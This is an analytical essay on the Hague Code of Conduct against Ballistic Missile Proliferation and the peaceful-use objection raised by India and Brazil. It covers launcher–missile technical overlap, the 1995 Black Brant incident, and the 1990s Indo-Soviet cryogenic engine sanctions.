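# Space launch programmes and the peaceful-use objection to the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation

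## What the Hague Code asks of states, and who stands outside it

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation is a voluntary agreement, open to all states since November 2002. Its members promise restraint with ballistic missiles and give one another advance notice of missile tests and satellite launches. From the start, India, Brazil and some other states objected to pairing the two. Their peaceful-use objection was that a rule against weapons should not restrict civilian use of the same technology or cast suspicion on it. The Code is politically but not legally binding, so a government that ignores it may be embarrassed but does not violate a treaty.

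A ballistic missile is a rocket-powered weapon whose engines burn out early in the flight, after which the payload coasts unpowered to a target on Earth. A space launch vehicle, or launcher (SLV in official texts), is a rocket that puts a payload into orbit. Both need powerful engines, guidance, and a way to drop spent stages. Technology like this, with both civilian and military uses, is called dual-use. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how easily a country can turn one kind of rocket into the other.

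States that already have such technology have mostly tried to control it through a supplier club, a group of states that coordinate what they refuse to export. For rockets, this is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the Group of Seven industrial countries founded in 1987. Its members have no treaty and apply common guidelines through their own export laws. The strictest guidelines cover complete rockets, including both ballistic missiles and space launchers, and drones, if they can carry a 500 kg payload at least 300 km. They also cover major subsystems such as stages and engines. Members start from a strong presumption that they will refuse these exports, and they don't export the factories to make them at all. They decide case by case on a longer list of parts, materials and equipment. Members state in the guidelines that they do not wish to impede national space programmes,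 provided those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological).

The Code began with MTCR members, who took up the idea in 1999. *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes what followed. The members issued a first draft at Helsinki in October 2000 and agreed at Ottawa in September 2001 on a version to show non-members. More than 80 states discussed it in Paris in February 2002, but negotiators still had not agreed how to protect peaceful launchers without helping missile builders. Nearly 100 states, including China, India, Israel and Pakistan, discussed it in Madrid that June. Ninety-three states subscribed when the Code opened in The Hague on 25 November 2002. By then the drafters had removed a section on cooperation with states that gave up rockets, leaving one line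 in the preamble about cooperative measures that subscribers "may wish to consider".

### What subscribing states promise

The adopted text, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reprinted as *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), is about two pages long. Four of its principles concern space. In 2(e) the subscribing states confirm their commitment to a 1996 United Nations declaration on cooperation in space, which gives particular weight to the needs of developing countries. In 2(f) they recognise that states "should not be excluded" from the peaceful benefits of space, but that in reaping those benefits they "must not contribute" to the spread of ballistic missiles capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction. The wording on non-proliferation is therefore stronger than the wording on access to space. Under 2(g),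 launcher programmes should not be used to conceal missile programmes, and under 2(h), both kinds of programme need "appropriate transparency measures".

The conduct that 2(g) rules out would be hard to defend, but a civilian space agency might resent that the suspicion falls on launcher programmes. The drafters mention concealment twice, here and in the clause on foreign assistance, and both times they describe a launcher programme being used to hide a missile programme.

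The general measures in clause 3 are where the treatment of missiles and launchers differs most. Subscribing states promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings "where possible". Each government judges for itself what is possible. Nothing comparable applies to launchers: a state can build as many as it likes, as large as it likes, and stay within the Code. (Clause 3 also commits subscribers to abide by the three main space treaties, on the use of outer space, liability for damage, and registration of objects in orbit.)

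Subscribing states undertake not to assist a missile programme in a country that might be developing weapons of mass destruction in breach of its treaty obligations. For space launchers, they undertake to exercise "the necessary vigilance" when they consider assistance to a programme "in any other country". The launcher duty is milder, since a vigilant government can still agree to help, but it is also wider. It covers every foreign space programme, while the missile clause applies only when there is some ground for suspecting the recipient. The launcher clause probably has more practical effect than any other sentence in the Code on a state that buys rocket parts or expertise abroad, because it is addressed to that state's suppliers.

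Clause 4 contains the working machinery. Before a launch or test flight, a subscribing state sends the others a pre-launch notification. Once a year it also sends them a declaration of its policies and of what it launched in the year before. Austria handles the paperwork through an online platform. According to nonproliferation.eu, the website of an EU-funded project that promotes the Code, subscription costs nothing and gives a state access to what the other subscribers have sent in. The terms for the two kinds of rocket overlap without being identical:

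| Measure in clause 4 | Ballistic missiles | Space launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before each launch | Generic class, time window, launch area, planned direction | The same |
| Yearly number of launches, by generic class | Yes | Yes, for expendable launchers |
| Yearly outline of policy | Yes; launch sites are only an example of what a state might include | Yes, together with land launch sites, for expendable launchers |
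| International observers at launch sites | No provision | States consider inviting them, and decide how much access to give |
| Allowance for commercial confidentiality | No provision | Yes, for the yearly declarations and the visits |

The Code asks more of space launch programmes than of missile programmes when it comes to declaring launch sites and inviting observers. A subscribing state should declare where it launches satellites, but naming its missile ranges is only a suggestion. The Code also provides for observers to visit satellite launch sites, but not missile ranges. Presumably the negotiators asked for openness where they thought they could get it, and armed forces are less willing than space agencies to receive visitors. The difference is odd in an agreement against missiles, though it matters much less because the visits are voluntary.

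The yearly declaration covers "expendable" launch vehicles, a term that in 2002 left out little besides the American Space Shuttle. Today the world's busiest launcher, SpaceX's Falcon 9, reuses its first stage, and on a literal reading it's unclear whether its flights belong in the declaration. The duty to notify before launch isn't limited to expendable rockets, so it covers reusable ones too.

Clause 4(c) also matters for the objection, because it provides that carrying out these measures "does not serve as justification" for the programmes they apply to. For missiles, this is clearly meant to stop a government from using its record of notifications to justify a new weapon. But the clause also covers space launchers, so a state can declare its space programme, announce every flight and let observers onto the launch pad without the other subscribers thereby endorsing the programme.

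### What the Code leaves out

The Code allows subscribers to possess ballistic missiles and pursue space launches, according to nonproliferation.eu. NTI notes that no inspectors check the declarations and no sanctions follow a breach. Subscribing states meet once a year, decide by consensus, and have at most a mandate to set up a voluntary procedure for questions about one another's programmes. Even founding members have been slow to comply. In May 2010, more than seven years after subscribing, the United States reportedly wrote to the Code's secretariat agreeing to give notice of most of its missile and satellite launches.

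The Code also sets no range or payload threshold. The MTCR uses 300 km and 500 kg, but the Code uses only the phrase "capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction", which it does not define. That phrase limits the commitment to restraint. The sentence on pre-launch notification covers ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles without that qualification, so each launching state decides how small a rocket must be to be exempt from notification.

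The Code is just as loose about timing. It encourages early notice but sets no deadline, so a subscriber could give only a few hours' warning and still comply with the letter of it. In July 2026 China, which has not subscribed, tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile over the Pacific, which landed about 300 km east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand, but the US State Department complained that its own notice had arrived only a few hours ahead and with too little detail. nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) recounts that the United States and forty other countries responded in August at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva. They called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space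 launchers. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political.

The Code does not cover cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere under engine power, like small pilotless aircraft, and can also carry nuclear warheads. NTI reports that negotiators still listed long-range cruise missiles as an unsettled issue in February 2002. The text they adopted that November does not mention them. A subscribing state therefore owes the others notice of a weather satellite launch but not of a nuclear-capable cruise missile test. Of the Code's gaps, this is probably the strongest support for the complaint that its scope follows the type of rocket more closely than the danger.

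### Who has joined and who has not

Most subscribing states joined early. The list of subscribers on nonproliferation.eu shows 101 subscriptions in 2002, so about eight states followed the original 93 within weeks. By late 2008 there were 130. India joined in 2016, and Qatar became the 145th subscriber in March 2024. The number was still 145 in August 2026, despite considerable efforts to recruit more states. The EU has funded support for the Code since 2008 and committed more than a million euros in its latest round, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026).

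More states support the Code than have joined it. The UN General Assembly has passed eleven resolutions in its favour since 2004, most recently in December 2024, by 172 votes to 2 with 10 abstentions. At least 27 of the states that voted in favour had not joined the Code. The sponsors were plainly aware of the peaceful-use objection. Their October draft, the UN General Assembly's *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2024), invited states, particularly those with launchers and missiles, to subscribe, "bearing in mind the right to use space for peaceful purposes", although the Code itself never calls this a right.

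Subscription to the Hague Code is lowest in the regions where missiles matter most. The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group, in *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025), found that only a minority of states in the Middle East, East Asia and Southern Asia had subscribed, and expected few more to do so soon. It cites an estimate that 90% of the ballistic missiles fired in combat between 1945 and 2017 were fired in the Middle East. The group counts at least ten states in that region that possess ballistic missiles, of which only Qatar and Türkiye have subscribed. Iraq and Jordan have also subscribed but are not among the ten.

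The table lists the main states that have not subscribed to the Code. They include Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, whose status is easy to get wrong because so many of their neighbours have joined.

| State outside the Code | Ballistic missiles | Space launcher |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | Yes | No |
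| Egypt | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Short-range only | No; research rockets |
| Brazil | No | In development; past attempts failed to reach orbit |
| Mexico | No | No |

Every state in the table with a working launcher also has ballistic missiles, as India did during its fourteen years outside the Code. Only Brazil comes close to the case the peaceful-use objection describes, a country with a serious launcher programme and no ballistic missiles. Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have missiles but no launcher of their own, so the Code's treatment of space rockets is unlikely to be their main reason for staying out. Indonesia is harder to place because it has never subscribed, yet in August 2026 it supported the call for a day's notice of both missile and space launches.

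## The drafters' case: a rocket that can reach orbit can nearly serve as a missile

The first argument for covering launchers is that they share engines, staging and guidance with long-range ballistic missiles. Mark Smith, in *On Thin Ice*, a 2002 article on the draft Code, judged that the "great bulk" of launcher technology is interchangeable with missile technology. In 2025, the Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group listed differences in structure, propulsion, staging, guidance and payload, but still described the underlying technologies as "inherently intertwined".

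Smith (2002) argues in *Rules for the Road* that a space programme automatically gives a country the potential to build missiles, even if it has no missile programme. The drafters did not claim that every country with a launcher wants missiles, but a neighbour who sees only the rocket has to guess what the country intends. *On Thin Ice*, also by Smith, describes how MTCR members set out in 1999 to separate missile development from launcher development. This proved so difficult that their proposals centred on policy declarations and openness about launchers. The Code's rules on launchers are therefore partly a substitute for a technical test, because nobody had managed to write one.

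The drafters also disagreed about how similar space launchers and ballistic missiles are. Ahlström, in *Non-proliferation of ballistic missiles*, written soon after the conference that launched the Code, calls this the most fundamental problem of the negotiation. Some states considered the two more or less completely equivalent, while others thought the difference clear enough to allow peaceful cooperation. If they are nearly equivalent, a supplier can hardly help a foreign space agency without also helping that country's missile designers.

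### How a space programme could hide a missile programme

A government that wants long-range missiles can do much of the work in public if it calls the product a space launcher. It can fire large motors on test stands, practise separating stages in flight and train engineers. Foreign suppliers will probably ask fewer questions about an order from a space agency than one from an army.

Kolja Brockmann and Markus Schiller, in a 2023 analysis for SIPRI, describe two ways a state could obtain missile technology through the space industry today. It could order parts for its national space programme, or for a local launch company, and divert them to a missile. Or it could invest in a foreign launch company, ask to see the technology and pass it on. They think someone is more likely to acquire a particular component to get past a setback in a missile programme than to use a small launcher as a crude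 missile. The drafters' case requires only that motors, stages or know-how move from space programmes to missile programmes, not that whole launchers become missiles.

In a submission to the United Nations panel of experts on missiles, Japan said that launcher technologies are "inherently similar to those of ballistic missiles" (quoted in Smith 2002, *Stuck on the Launch Pad*). It concluded that countries claiming to run space programmes should comply fully with the treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

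The "therefore" in Japan's argument leaves out a step. Presumably Japan reasoned that a long-range missile is dangerous mainly because of its warhead, so a state that has verifiably given up such warheads has less to hide in its launchers. On that reasoning, the test applies to the rocket's owner, and the technical similarity between launchers and missiles only explains why a test is needed. India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), could not easily pass it. The Code is milder than Japan's argument because it does not require subscribing states to join the NPT. Ahlström thinks the drafters worded the clause on missile assistance so that India, Israel and Pakistan could take part.

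System Planning Corporation's *Non-Proliferation Issues*, a paper for an American commission on missile threats, reported that Japan had flown two kinds of launcher of its own and was developing two more. Any suspicion that the similarity argument casts on other countries' space programmes therefore applies to Japan's too.

### How much speed a missile needs

How far a coasting payload travels depends mostly on its speed at burnout, the moment the engines stop. For a flight that uses as little energy as possible, ignoring air and the Earth's rotation, the speed v follows:

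v² = (GM/R) × 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and φ is the range divided by R, in radians. The square root of GM/R is about 7.9 km/s, the speed at which an object would circle the Earth just above the ground if there were no air. For a range of 10,000 km, φ is 1.57 and sin(φ/2) is 0.71, so the fraction is 0.83. The required speed is 7.9 km/s times the square root of 0.83, or 7.2 km/s.

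The table gives results for several ranges, with the angle of climb at burnout and the maximum altitude, which follow from the same geometry. The MTCR's threshold is 300 km, and 5,500 km is the usual lower limit for an intercontinental missile. The low-orbit speed is SIPRI's figure for an altitude of 160 km.

| Flight | Speed at burnout | Kinetic energy per kg, relative to low orbit | Angle above horizontal at burnout | Highest point |
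|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1.7 km/s | 5% | 44° | 75 km |
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | 15% | 43° | 240 km |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | 61% | 33° | 1,040 km |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 85% | 23° | 1,320 km |
| Low orbit | 7.8 km/s | 100% | 0° | 160 km |

A 10,000 km missile needs about 92% of the speed of a satellite in low orbit, so any rocket that can put a payload into orbit has enough speed to drop the same payload almost anywhere on Earth. At a range of 20,000 km, halfway round the planet, the required speed equals that of a circular orbit at ground level. But a country with regional missiles may still be far from having a launcher, because a 1,000 km missile reaches less than two-fifths of orbital speed and carries 15% of the energy per kilogram. On speed alone, the "nearly" in the drafters' case is too cautious, because a launcher reaches a higher speed than a 10,000 km missile needs.

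The comparison is per kilogram, so it leaves out the weight of the payload. A rocket that can only just lift a 35 kg satellite into orbit will not carry a 500 kg warhead across an ocean. It can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance, though, which may be all that a state with a hostile neighbour wants.

Fuel is another omission. Suppose a single-stage rocket expels its exhaust at 3 km/s, a reasonable round number. Reaching 7.2 km/s leaves about 9% of the lift-off weight for structure and payload together, and reaching 7.8 km/s leaves about 7%. That small difference in speed reduces the weight available for both by nearly a fifth, so designers of launchers have less room for error than designers of missiles. Real rockets also lose speed to gravity and air resistance on the way up, and use several stages to compensate. The Earth's rotation adds up to 0.46 km/s for a launcher that flies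 east from near the equator, but a missile's direction depends on its target.

Most importantly, the formula covers the rocket's flight only until burnout. It does not account for whether the payload survives re-entry or how soon the rocket can launch after an order. The reply to the drafters rests mostly on these two points.

### The 1995 Norwegian rocket

The case for announcing space launches holds even if no launcher is ever converted into a missile. Early in a flight, a warning radar detects a large rocket climbing, and the crew may have only minutes to decide what it is. López García (2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano on monitoring launches, models ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and orbital launchers together and treats their ascents as sharing some features.

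On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile, with an altitude and distance that seemed to match the American submarine-launched Trident II. US European Command (EUCOM) says that Russia put nuclear forces on alert and that President Boris Yeltsin received the suitcase used to command them. It gives the rocket's peak altitude as 1,453 km, a little higher than a missile with a 10,000 km range would reach on its least-energy path, which makes the radar crew's mistake more understandable.

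Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo, naming the Black Brant XII, describing it as a four-stage rocket, and giving the launch site, the bearing and the areas of sea where each stage would fall. A notification under the Hague Code would contain little more. Perhaps the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or perhaps officials registered it and did not notice that this rocket was much bigger than the 600 or more that had flown from Andøya before.

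The letter gave a launch window of 15 January to 10 February, on any day between five in the morning and noon, which was too long to be of much use to a warning officer. It also said that no reply was necessary, so Norway had no way of knowing whether the right people had read it. The Code would not obviously have fixed either problem, because it does not limit the length of a window or require recipients to confirm that their radar crews have been told.

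In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange launch notifications through a joint centre that would also share early-warning data. Ahlström explains that the Code's drafters originally meant to copy this arrangement almost whole. When its implementation was delayed, they settled for a general provision and left the details for later.

The Black Brant was a sounding rocket, a type that carries instruments up and lets them fall back without reaching orbit. The MTCR lists sounding rockets separately from missiles and launchers, and Ahlström finds it unclear whether the Code covers them. A government could read the Code literally and conclude that it need not announce launches of the kind of rocket that caused the best-known false alarm.

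So the incident supports prompt and specific notice of every large rocket launch, rather than the Code's particular wording. The argument for notice is still the strongest part of the drafters' case. It would hold even if no launcher could ever become a weapon, because it depends only on what a radar operator sees, and giving notice adds very little work for a space agency that will publish its launch date anyway. The August 2026 call for a day's notice of missile and space launches rests on the same reasoning; its sponsors argued that notice reduces the risk of miscalculation without restricting military operations, according to nonproliferation.eu.

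### What a weapon needs beyond a launcher

Those who think the drafters exaggerate argue that armies and space agencies need different things from a rocket. A launch team can take months to prepare, wait for good weather and try again next year if the rocket fails, while a missile crew may have to fire at any hour, in any weather and under attack. Brockmann and Schiller add in their SIPRI analysis that an army needs a stock of identical missiles that work after long storage, whereas a space agency can build each launcher to order and change the design between flights. They conclude that launchers, as usually designed, are poorly suited to conversion into missiles, and that analysts can tell from the engineering whether a rocket under development is meant to be a launcher or a missile.

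The largest missing component is the re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. A satellite launcher doesn't need one because it never has to bring anything down. At 7.2 km/s, each kilogram of payload carries about 26 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly six times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. Nearly all of it has to go into the surrounding air and the heat shield without destroying the warhead or pushing it off course. For a regional missile at 3 km/s, the figure is 4.5 megajoules. The heat shield is therefore a serious obstacle to going straight from a launcher to an intercontinental missile, but a much smaller one to building a regional missile.

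Many launchers burn liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews have to load it shortly before launch. A missile that must stay ready for months needs solid fuel, or liquids that can stay in the tanks. A useful rule of thumb in the 1980s was that solid fuel suggested a missile and large liquid-fuelled stages suggested a launcher. Sabrina Barré and Emmanuelle Maitre, in a 2021 brief for nonproliferation.eu, argue that this and other outward signs are becoming less reliable. The table lists what a weapon needs, what a foreign government could hope to observe without an invitation, and what now makes those observations harder to interpret.

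| Military requirement | What outsiders can observe | What confuses the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A re-entry vehicle that survives and hits its target | Test flights that end in a fast descent to a target area, but little of the laboratory work | Civilian capsules also return from orbit |
| Fuel that keeps | Fuelling equipment and time spent on the pad | North Korea has built liquid-fuelled intercontinental missiles; some commercial launchers use solid fuel |
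| Mobility | Transporter vehicles, shelters, field exercises | Some companies plan road-mobile launchers; Iran's Safir used a missile transporter |
| Launch at short notice | How long preparations take | Customers now want satellites replaced quickly |
| Serial production | Large factories and stores, though not the number of rockets indoors | Rocket Lab builds its Electron launcher in series |
| Military flight tests | The number of tests, their conditions and flight paths | Some states field missiles after very few tests |

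Small commercial launchers cause most of the confusion between space rockets and missiles. Several companies are developing solid-fuel rockets that a crew could fire from a lorry or assemble from a few shipping containers. Commercial customers want quick launches from many places, as armies do. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) warned that many of these rockets may resemble ballistic missiles more closely than earlier launchers did.

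This makes Brockmann and Schiller's confidence less justified, and they acknowledge the trend themselves. Their method needs detailed engineering knowledge, which a foreign government may not have. It also works best on a complete rocket built for one purpose. It would work less well on a motor that suits both space launchers and missiles, and their own diversion scenarios are about motors.

### Which way conversion has run

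Historically, missiles have mostly been turned into launchers, although on speed alone launchers should make good missiles and missiles should need help to reach orbit. Maitre and Brillatz-Moreau (2022) note in *The HCoC and Space* that the Soviet Union launched the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, on 21 August 1957 and used a rocket derived from it to put Sputnik into orbit that October. The conversion took only about six weeks, partly because Sputnik weighed 84 kg and the R-7 was designed to carry a warhead of several tonnes.

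The United States did the same. Air University Press' *Assured Access*, a history of American military space launch, describes how the Atlas, Thor and Titan ballistic missiles became space launchers between 1957 and 1972. In DW's *A shared history* (2017), David Baker says it is very easy for one kind of rocket to play the role of the other. But his evidence is that early satellites flew on converted missiles, which shows only that it is easy to turn a missile into a space launcher.

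Technical analysts have found almost no cases of whole space launchers being turned into missiles. Brockmann and Schiller write for SIPRI that nobody has ever used a space launcher directly as a missile. Maire (2024), in *The Rise of Small Launchers*, found no known case of a state converting a small launcher into a ballistic missile, even in North Korea or Iran. The most likely reason is that a missile needs more than speed. It also needs readiness and reliability that launcher designers leave out, whereas an old missile's ability to launch quickly doesn't stop a space agency from using it as a launcher.

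India used one stage of its first satellite launcher, rather than the whole rocket, in a ballistic missile. The launcher, the SLV-3, put a satellite of about 35 kg into orbit on 18 July 1980. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) traces the SLV-3 to the Scout, a small American launcher that it considers easy to adapt into a short-range missile with a limited payload. In May 1989 India test-flew the Agni, a ballistic missile designed to carry about a tonne. Its first stage was the solid-fuel first stage of the SLV-3, and its second came from the Prithvi, a short-range liquid-fuelled missile.

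The Agni missile supports both sides. Its designers took over a large solid motor that the civilian SLV-3 programme had developed and proved, which saved India years of work on propulsion and is just the kind of transfer the drafters feared. But India still had to develop a re-entry vehicle, and it described the first Agni as a technology demonstrator, with surviving re-entry as one of the main things to demonstrate. This required flights that other governments could watch, nine years after the SLV-3 reached orbit, so India could not build the missile in secret.

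Few countries have ever been in a position to add to the one such case in several decades. Most states that had reached orbit on their own rockets by 2002 had drawn on missile work, so they had no need to turn a launcher into a missile. Only Japan and India clearly started with a civilian launcher. India later used a launcher stage in a missile, and Japan did not. Two cases are too few to show much about how often this would happen if many more countries built launchers, so the scarcity of past conversions is only weak evidence that they would remain rare.

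Maire adds two reasons to think states could transfer more between launchers and missiles than they have so far. Fractional orbital bombardment systems, weapons that put a warhead into orbit and brake it before it completes a circuit, show that engineers can design a launcher and a missile around a common core from the start. Suborbital flights show that a launcher can fly a missile's path if its operators choose. He still thinks the differences between the two rule out a simple and complete transfer.

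The drafters' case is weaker for more recent space programmes. Sheldon (2024), in *Ballistic-missile Proliferation and the Rise of Middle Eastern Space Programmes*, argues that launcher and missile development have largely separated in most countries, except Iran and North Korea. Commercial companies want reusable stages and precise orbits, which are of little use in a missile, and a state that only wants satellites in orbit can buy a launch abroad. But Sheldon also names Israel alongside Iran as a country that has pursued longer-range missiles under the guise of building launchers. He also partly credits export controls with keeping commercial technology out of missiles. If he is right, the separation is partly a result of those controls, and it would be risky to treat it as proof that they were unnecessary.

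### What outsiders can tell apart, and what inspection would cost

A flight is the easiest thing to classify. The Space Review, discussing a North Korean launch then in preparation, named heading, performance and flight angle as the main clues. The angle helps because, as the speed table shows, a rocket bound for low orbit is flying almost level when its last stage burns out, while one on a least-energy path to a target 10,000 km away is still climbing at about 23 degrees. A government with good radars or warning satellites can see this without anyone's permission. Most countries have neither, and those that do must watch an unidentified rocket climb for several minutes before they can tell. Pre-launch notification takes only a message and tells other governments about the launch before those minutes begin.

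A missile force in service is also fairly easy to recognise, because it needs crews, vehicles, storage sites and exercises. A weapon still in development is harder to recognise, because foreign analysts would want to know about its fuel, guidance and intended payload, and would probably need access to the site or the builders' cooperation to find out.

The Code addresses this concern through voluntary visits to launch sites. Norway hosted one in December 2004, and Japan hosted another at Tanegashima on 16 and 17 November 2005. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *International Observation of JAXA Tanegashima Space Center as Confidence-Building Measure* (2005) lists the United States, France, Canada, Russia, Germany and Norway as the countries due to send observers. Such a visit takes the host a couple of days and requires some care with commercial secrets. Observers can learn whether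 a pad is suited to a quick launch and how long fuelling takes, and perhaps see the satellite, but they do not learn how many spare motors the factory has made or where those motors went. Because the visits are voluntary, a government with something to hide need not invite observers.

Tracking motors is possible, but it requires inspectors at the factory. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after they agreed in 1987 to abolish their intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union kept building a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked from the outside like that of the banned SS-20. To tell them apart, the United States kept up to thirty inspectors at the gate of the assembly plant in Votkinsk for about thirteen years, and the Soviet Union could do the same at an American plant.

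Those inspections covered one factory, in a country that had accepted them by treaty. For small launchers alone, SIPRI (2024) counted at least 98 companies in 28 states, eight of them outside the MTCR. Maire put the number of programmes at around 178 in 2023 and expected few to last. Permanently inspecting them all would cost far too much for an industry in which most rockets may never fly, so a workable scheme would have to focus on the few plants that make large solid motors. Even there, inspectors could not stop engineers from taking their knowledge to other employers, and Brockmann and Schiller warned in their SIPRI analysis that such moves are frequent, as launch companies fail or rivals buy them.

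## India's and Brazil's case: a right to space technology

India objected to the Code mainly because it expected suppliers to use it in ways that would impair cooperation on civilian projects. Ahlström reports that, for this reason, India consistently opposed the parts of the draft that treated civilian launchers and military missiles as technologically equivalent. At the Paris meeting of February 2002, several delegations feared that stressing the technical link would hold back civilian space programmes, and they wanted stronger language on the right to use space peacefully.

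The objection's legal claim is that every state has a right to use space, and that a rule about missiles should not put this right in doubt. Its practical claim is that suppliers will refuse to sell to a foreign space agency they see as a possible missile builder. India and Brazil had much better evidence for the practical claim.

### What space law promises

The legal claim starts from Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its first paragraph, reproduced in the FAA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their wealth or scientific development. The second paragraph makes space free for all states to use "without discrimination of any kind, on a basis of equality".

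These two paragraphs conflict once some countries have rockets and others want them. A government that wants help can cite the first, and one that would rather not help can cite the second, since freedom to use space presumably includes freedom to choose partners.

Developing countries spent eight years trying to make the first paragraph prevail, according to *The 1996 UN-Declaration on "Space Benefits"* (Benkö and Schrogl, 1996). In 1988 they got the subject onto the agenda of the legal subcommittee of the UN's committee on outer space, which then spent about three years on questionnaires. In 1991 nine developing countries proposed principles that would have obliged rich countries to cooperate and to transfer money and technology automatically. The industrialised countries refused to discuss the proposal, and a milder version in 1993 also failed. Germany and France made a counter-proposal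 in 1995, based on states' freedom to decide every aspect of their cooperation. Brazil, by then leading the developing countries, replied with a far more conciliatory draft, and the three delegations merged the two texts in 1996.

Subscribing states confirm their commitment to General Assembly resolution 51/122, the *Declaration on International Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space*, in clause 2(e) of the Hague Code. The declaration says that all states, especially those with space capabilities, should promote cooperation and pay particular attention to developing countries. Its goals include helping interested states to develop space capabilities and making it easier to exchange technology. But the exchange is to be "on a mutually acceptable basis", and paragraph 2 leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation", which a government can cite to defend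 its refusal to sell a rocket engine.

Benkö and Schrogl call the declaration an authoritative interpretation of Article I. They were members of the German delegation, which wanted this outcome, and an Indian lawyer might put more weight on the word "equitable" in the same paragraph. Still, it's hard to find a right to buy technology in a text whose sponsors gave up compulsory transfers to get it adopted. The Outer Space Treaty also has no clause like Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which on paper gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes.

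Article I does support the narrower claim that a group of states cannot forbid another country to launch satellites merely by agreeing among themselves, but the Code contains no such ban. Brazil had helped write the 1996 declaration, so its diplomats presumably understood that the Code's reference to it would oblige suppliers to do little.

### India's cryogenic engines

The practical claim rested mainly on India's purchase of cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. India needed a powerful upper stage with this kind of engine to send heavy communications satellites towards geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

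In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the commercial arm of the Soviet space industry, for two flight-ready cryogenic stages and the technology to build more in India. The stages were meant for the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), which India had approved two months earlier. *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, puts the price at 2.35 billion rupees, about $120 million, with an option on three more stages.

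The sale was plainly contrary to the MTCR's guidelines. The strictest category includes rocket engines with a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time, which equals the mass of propellant multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. The Soviet stage held 12.5 tonnes of propellant, and hydrogen engines typically have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s:

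12,500 kg × 4,500 m/s ≈ 56 million newton-seconds

This is about 50 times the limit, as The Week also finds. But by the same specifications, the engine was poorly suited to a missile. With a thrust of 7.5 tonnes, it would have taken nearly 13 minutes to burn its propellant, while all the stages of a typical intercontinental missile burn for a total of three to five minutes. The propellants also boil away, so a crew could not keep the stage fuelled and ready for months. The Week notes that no country had fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine.

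The US government did not accept that any of this mattered, and on 11 May 1992 it imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. For two years neither could receive licensed American exports, sell to the United States or win US government contracts. The State Department's deputy spokesman, Richard Boucher, said there was "no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes" (Scherr, 1992, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*). He argued that the technology was virtually identical whatever its purpose, so restrictions had to be based on the technology itself. India objected to the same reasoning in the Code ten years later.

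American officials also pressed Russia, which had inherited the contract as seller. They offered it access to the commercial launch market and a part in the space station, together worth far more than the sale to India. In July 1993 the head of the Russian Space Agency announced that Russia would supply finished engines but no further technology or production facilities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that India was to buy four engines under the revised deal, with provision for another three. It also reported that Indian scientists claimed their colleagues had obtained the drawings anyway.

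In March 1994 a minister told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house of parliament, that the United States would not lift the sanctions until India gave up further imports of the technology and production equipment, assured Russia that it would use the stages only to launch satellites on the GSLV, and committed itself to missile export controls consistent with the MTCR. He responded that the contract already contained adequate assurances of civilian use, and he described the MTCR's controls as ad hoc and discriminatory (Rajya Sabha, *US Pre-conditions on ISRO*, 1994).

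India's own cryogenic stage first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, according to a government statement in the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014). The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argues that this should have happened two decades earlier. The cancelled technology transfer probably does not explain the whole delay. Russian engines allowed the GSLV to fly from 2001, and the first Indian-built cryogenic stage failed in 2010. The Week partly blames ISRO for signing the deal without taking the MTCR seriously. ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar had warned that sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure.

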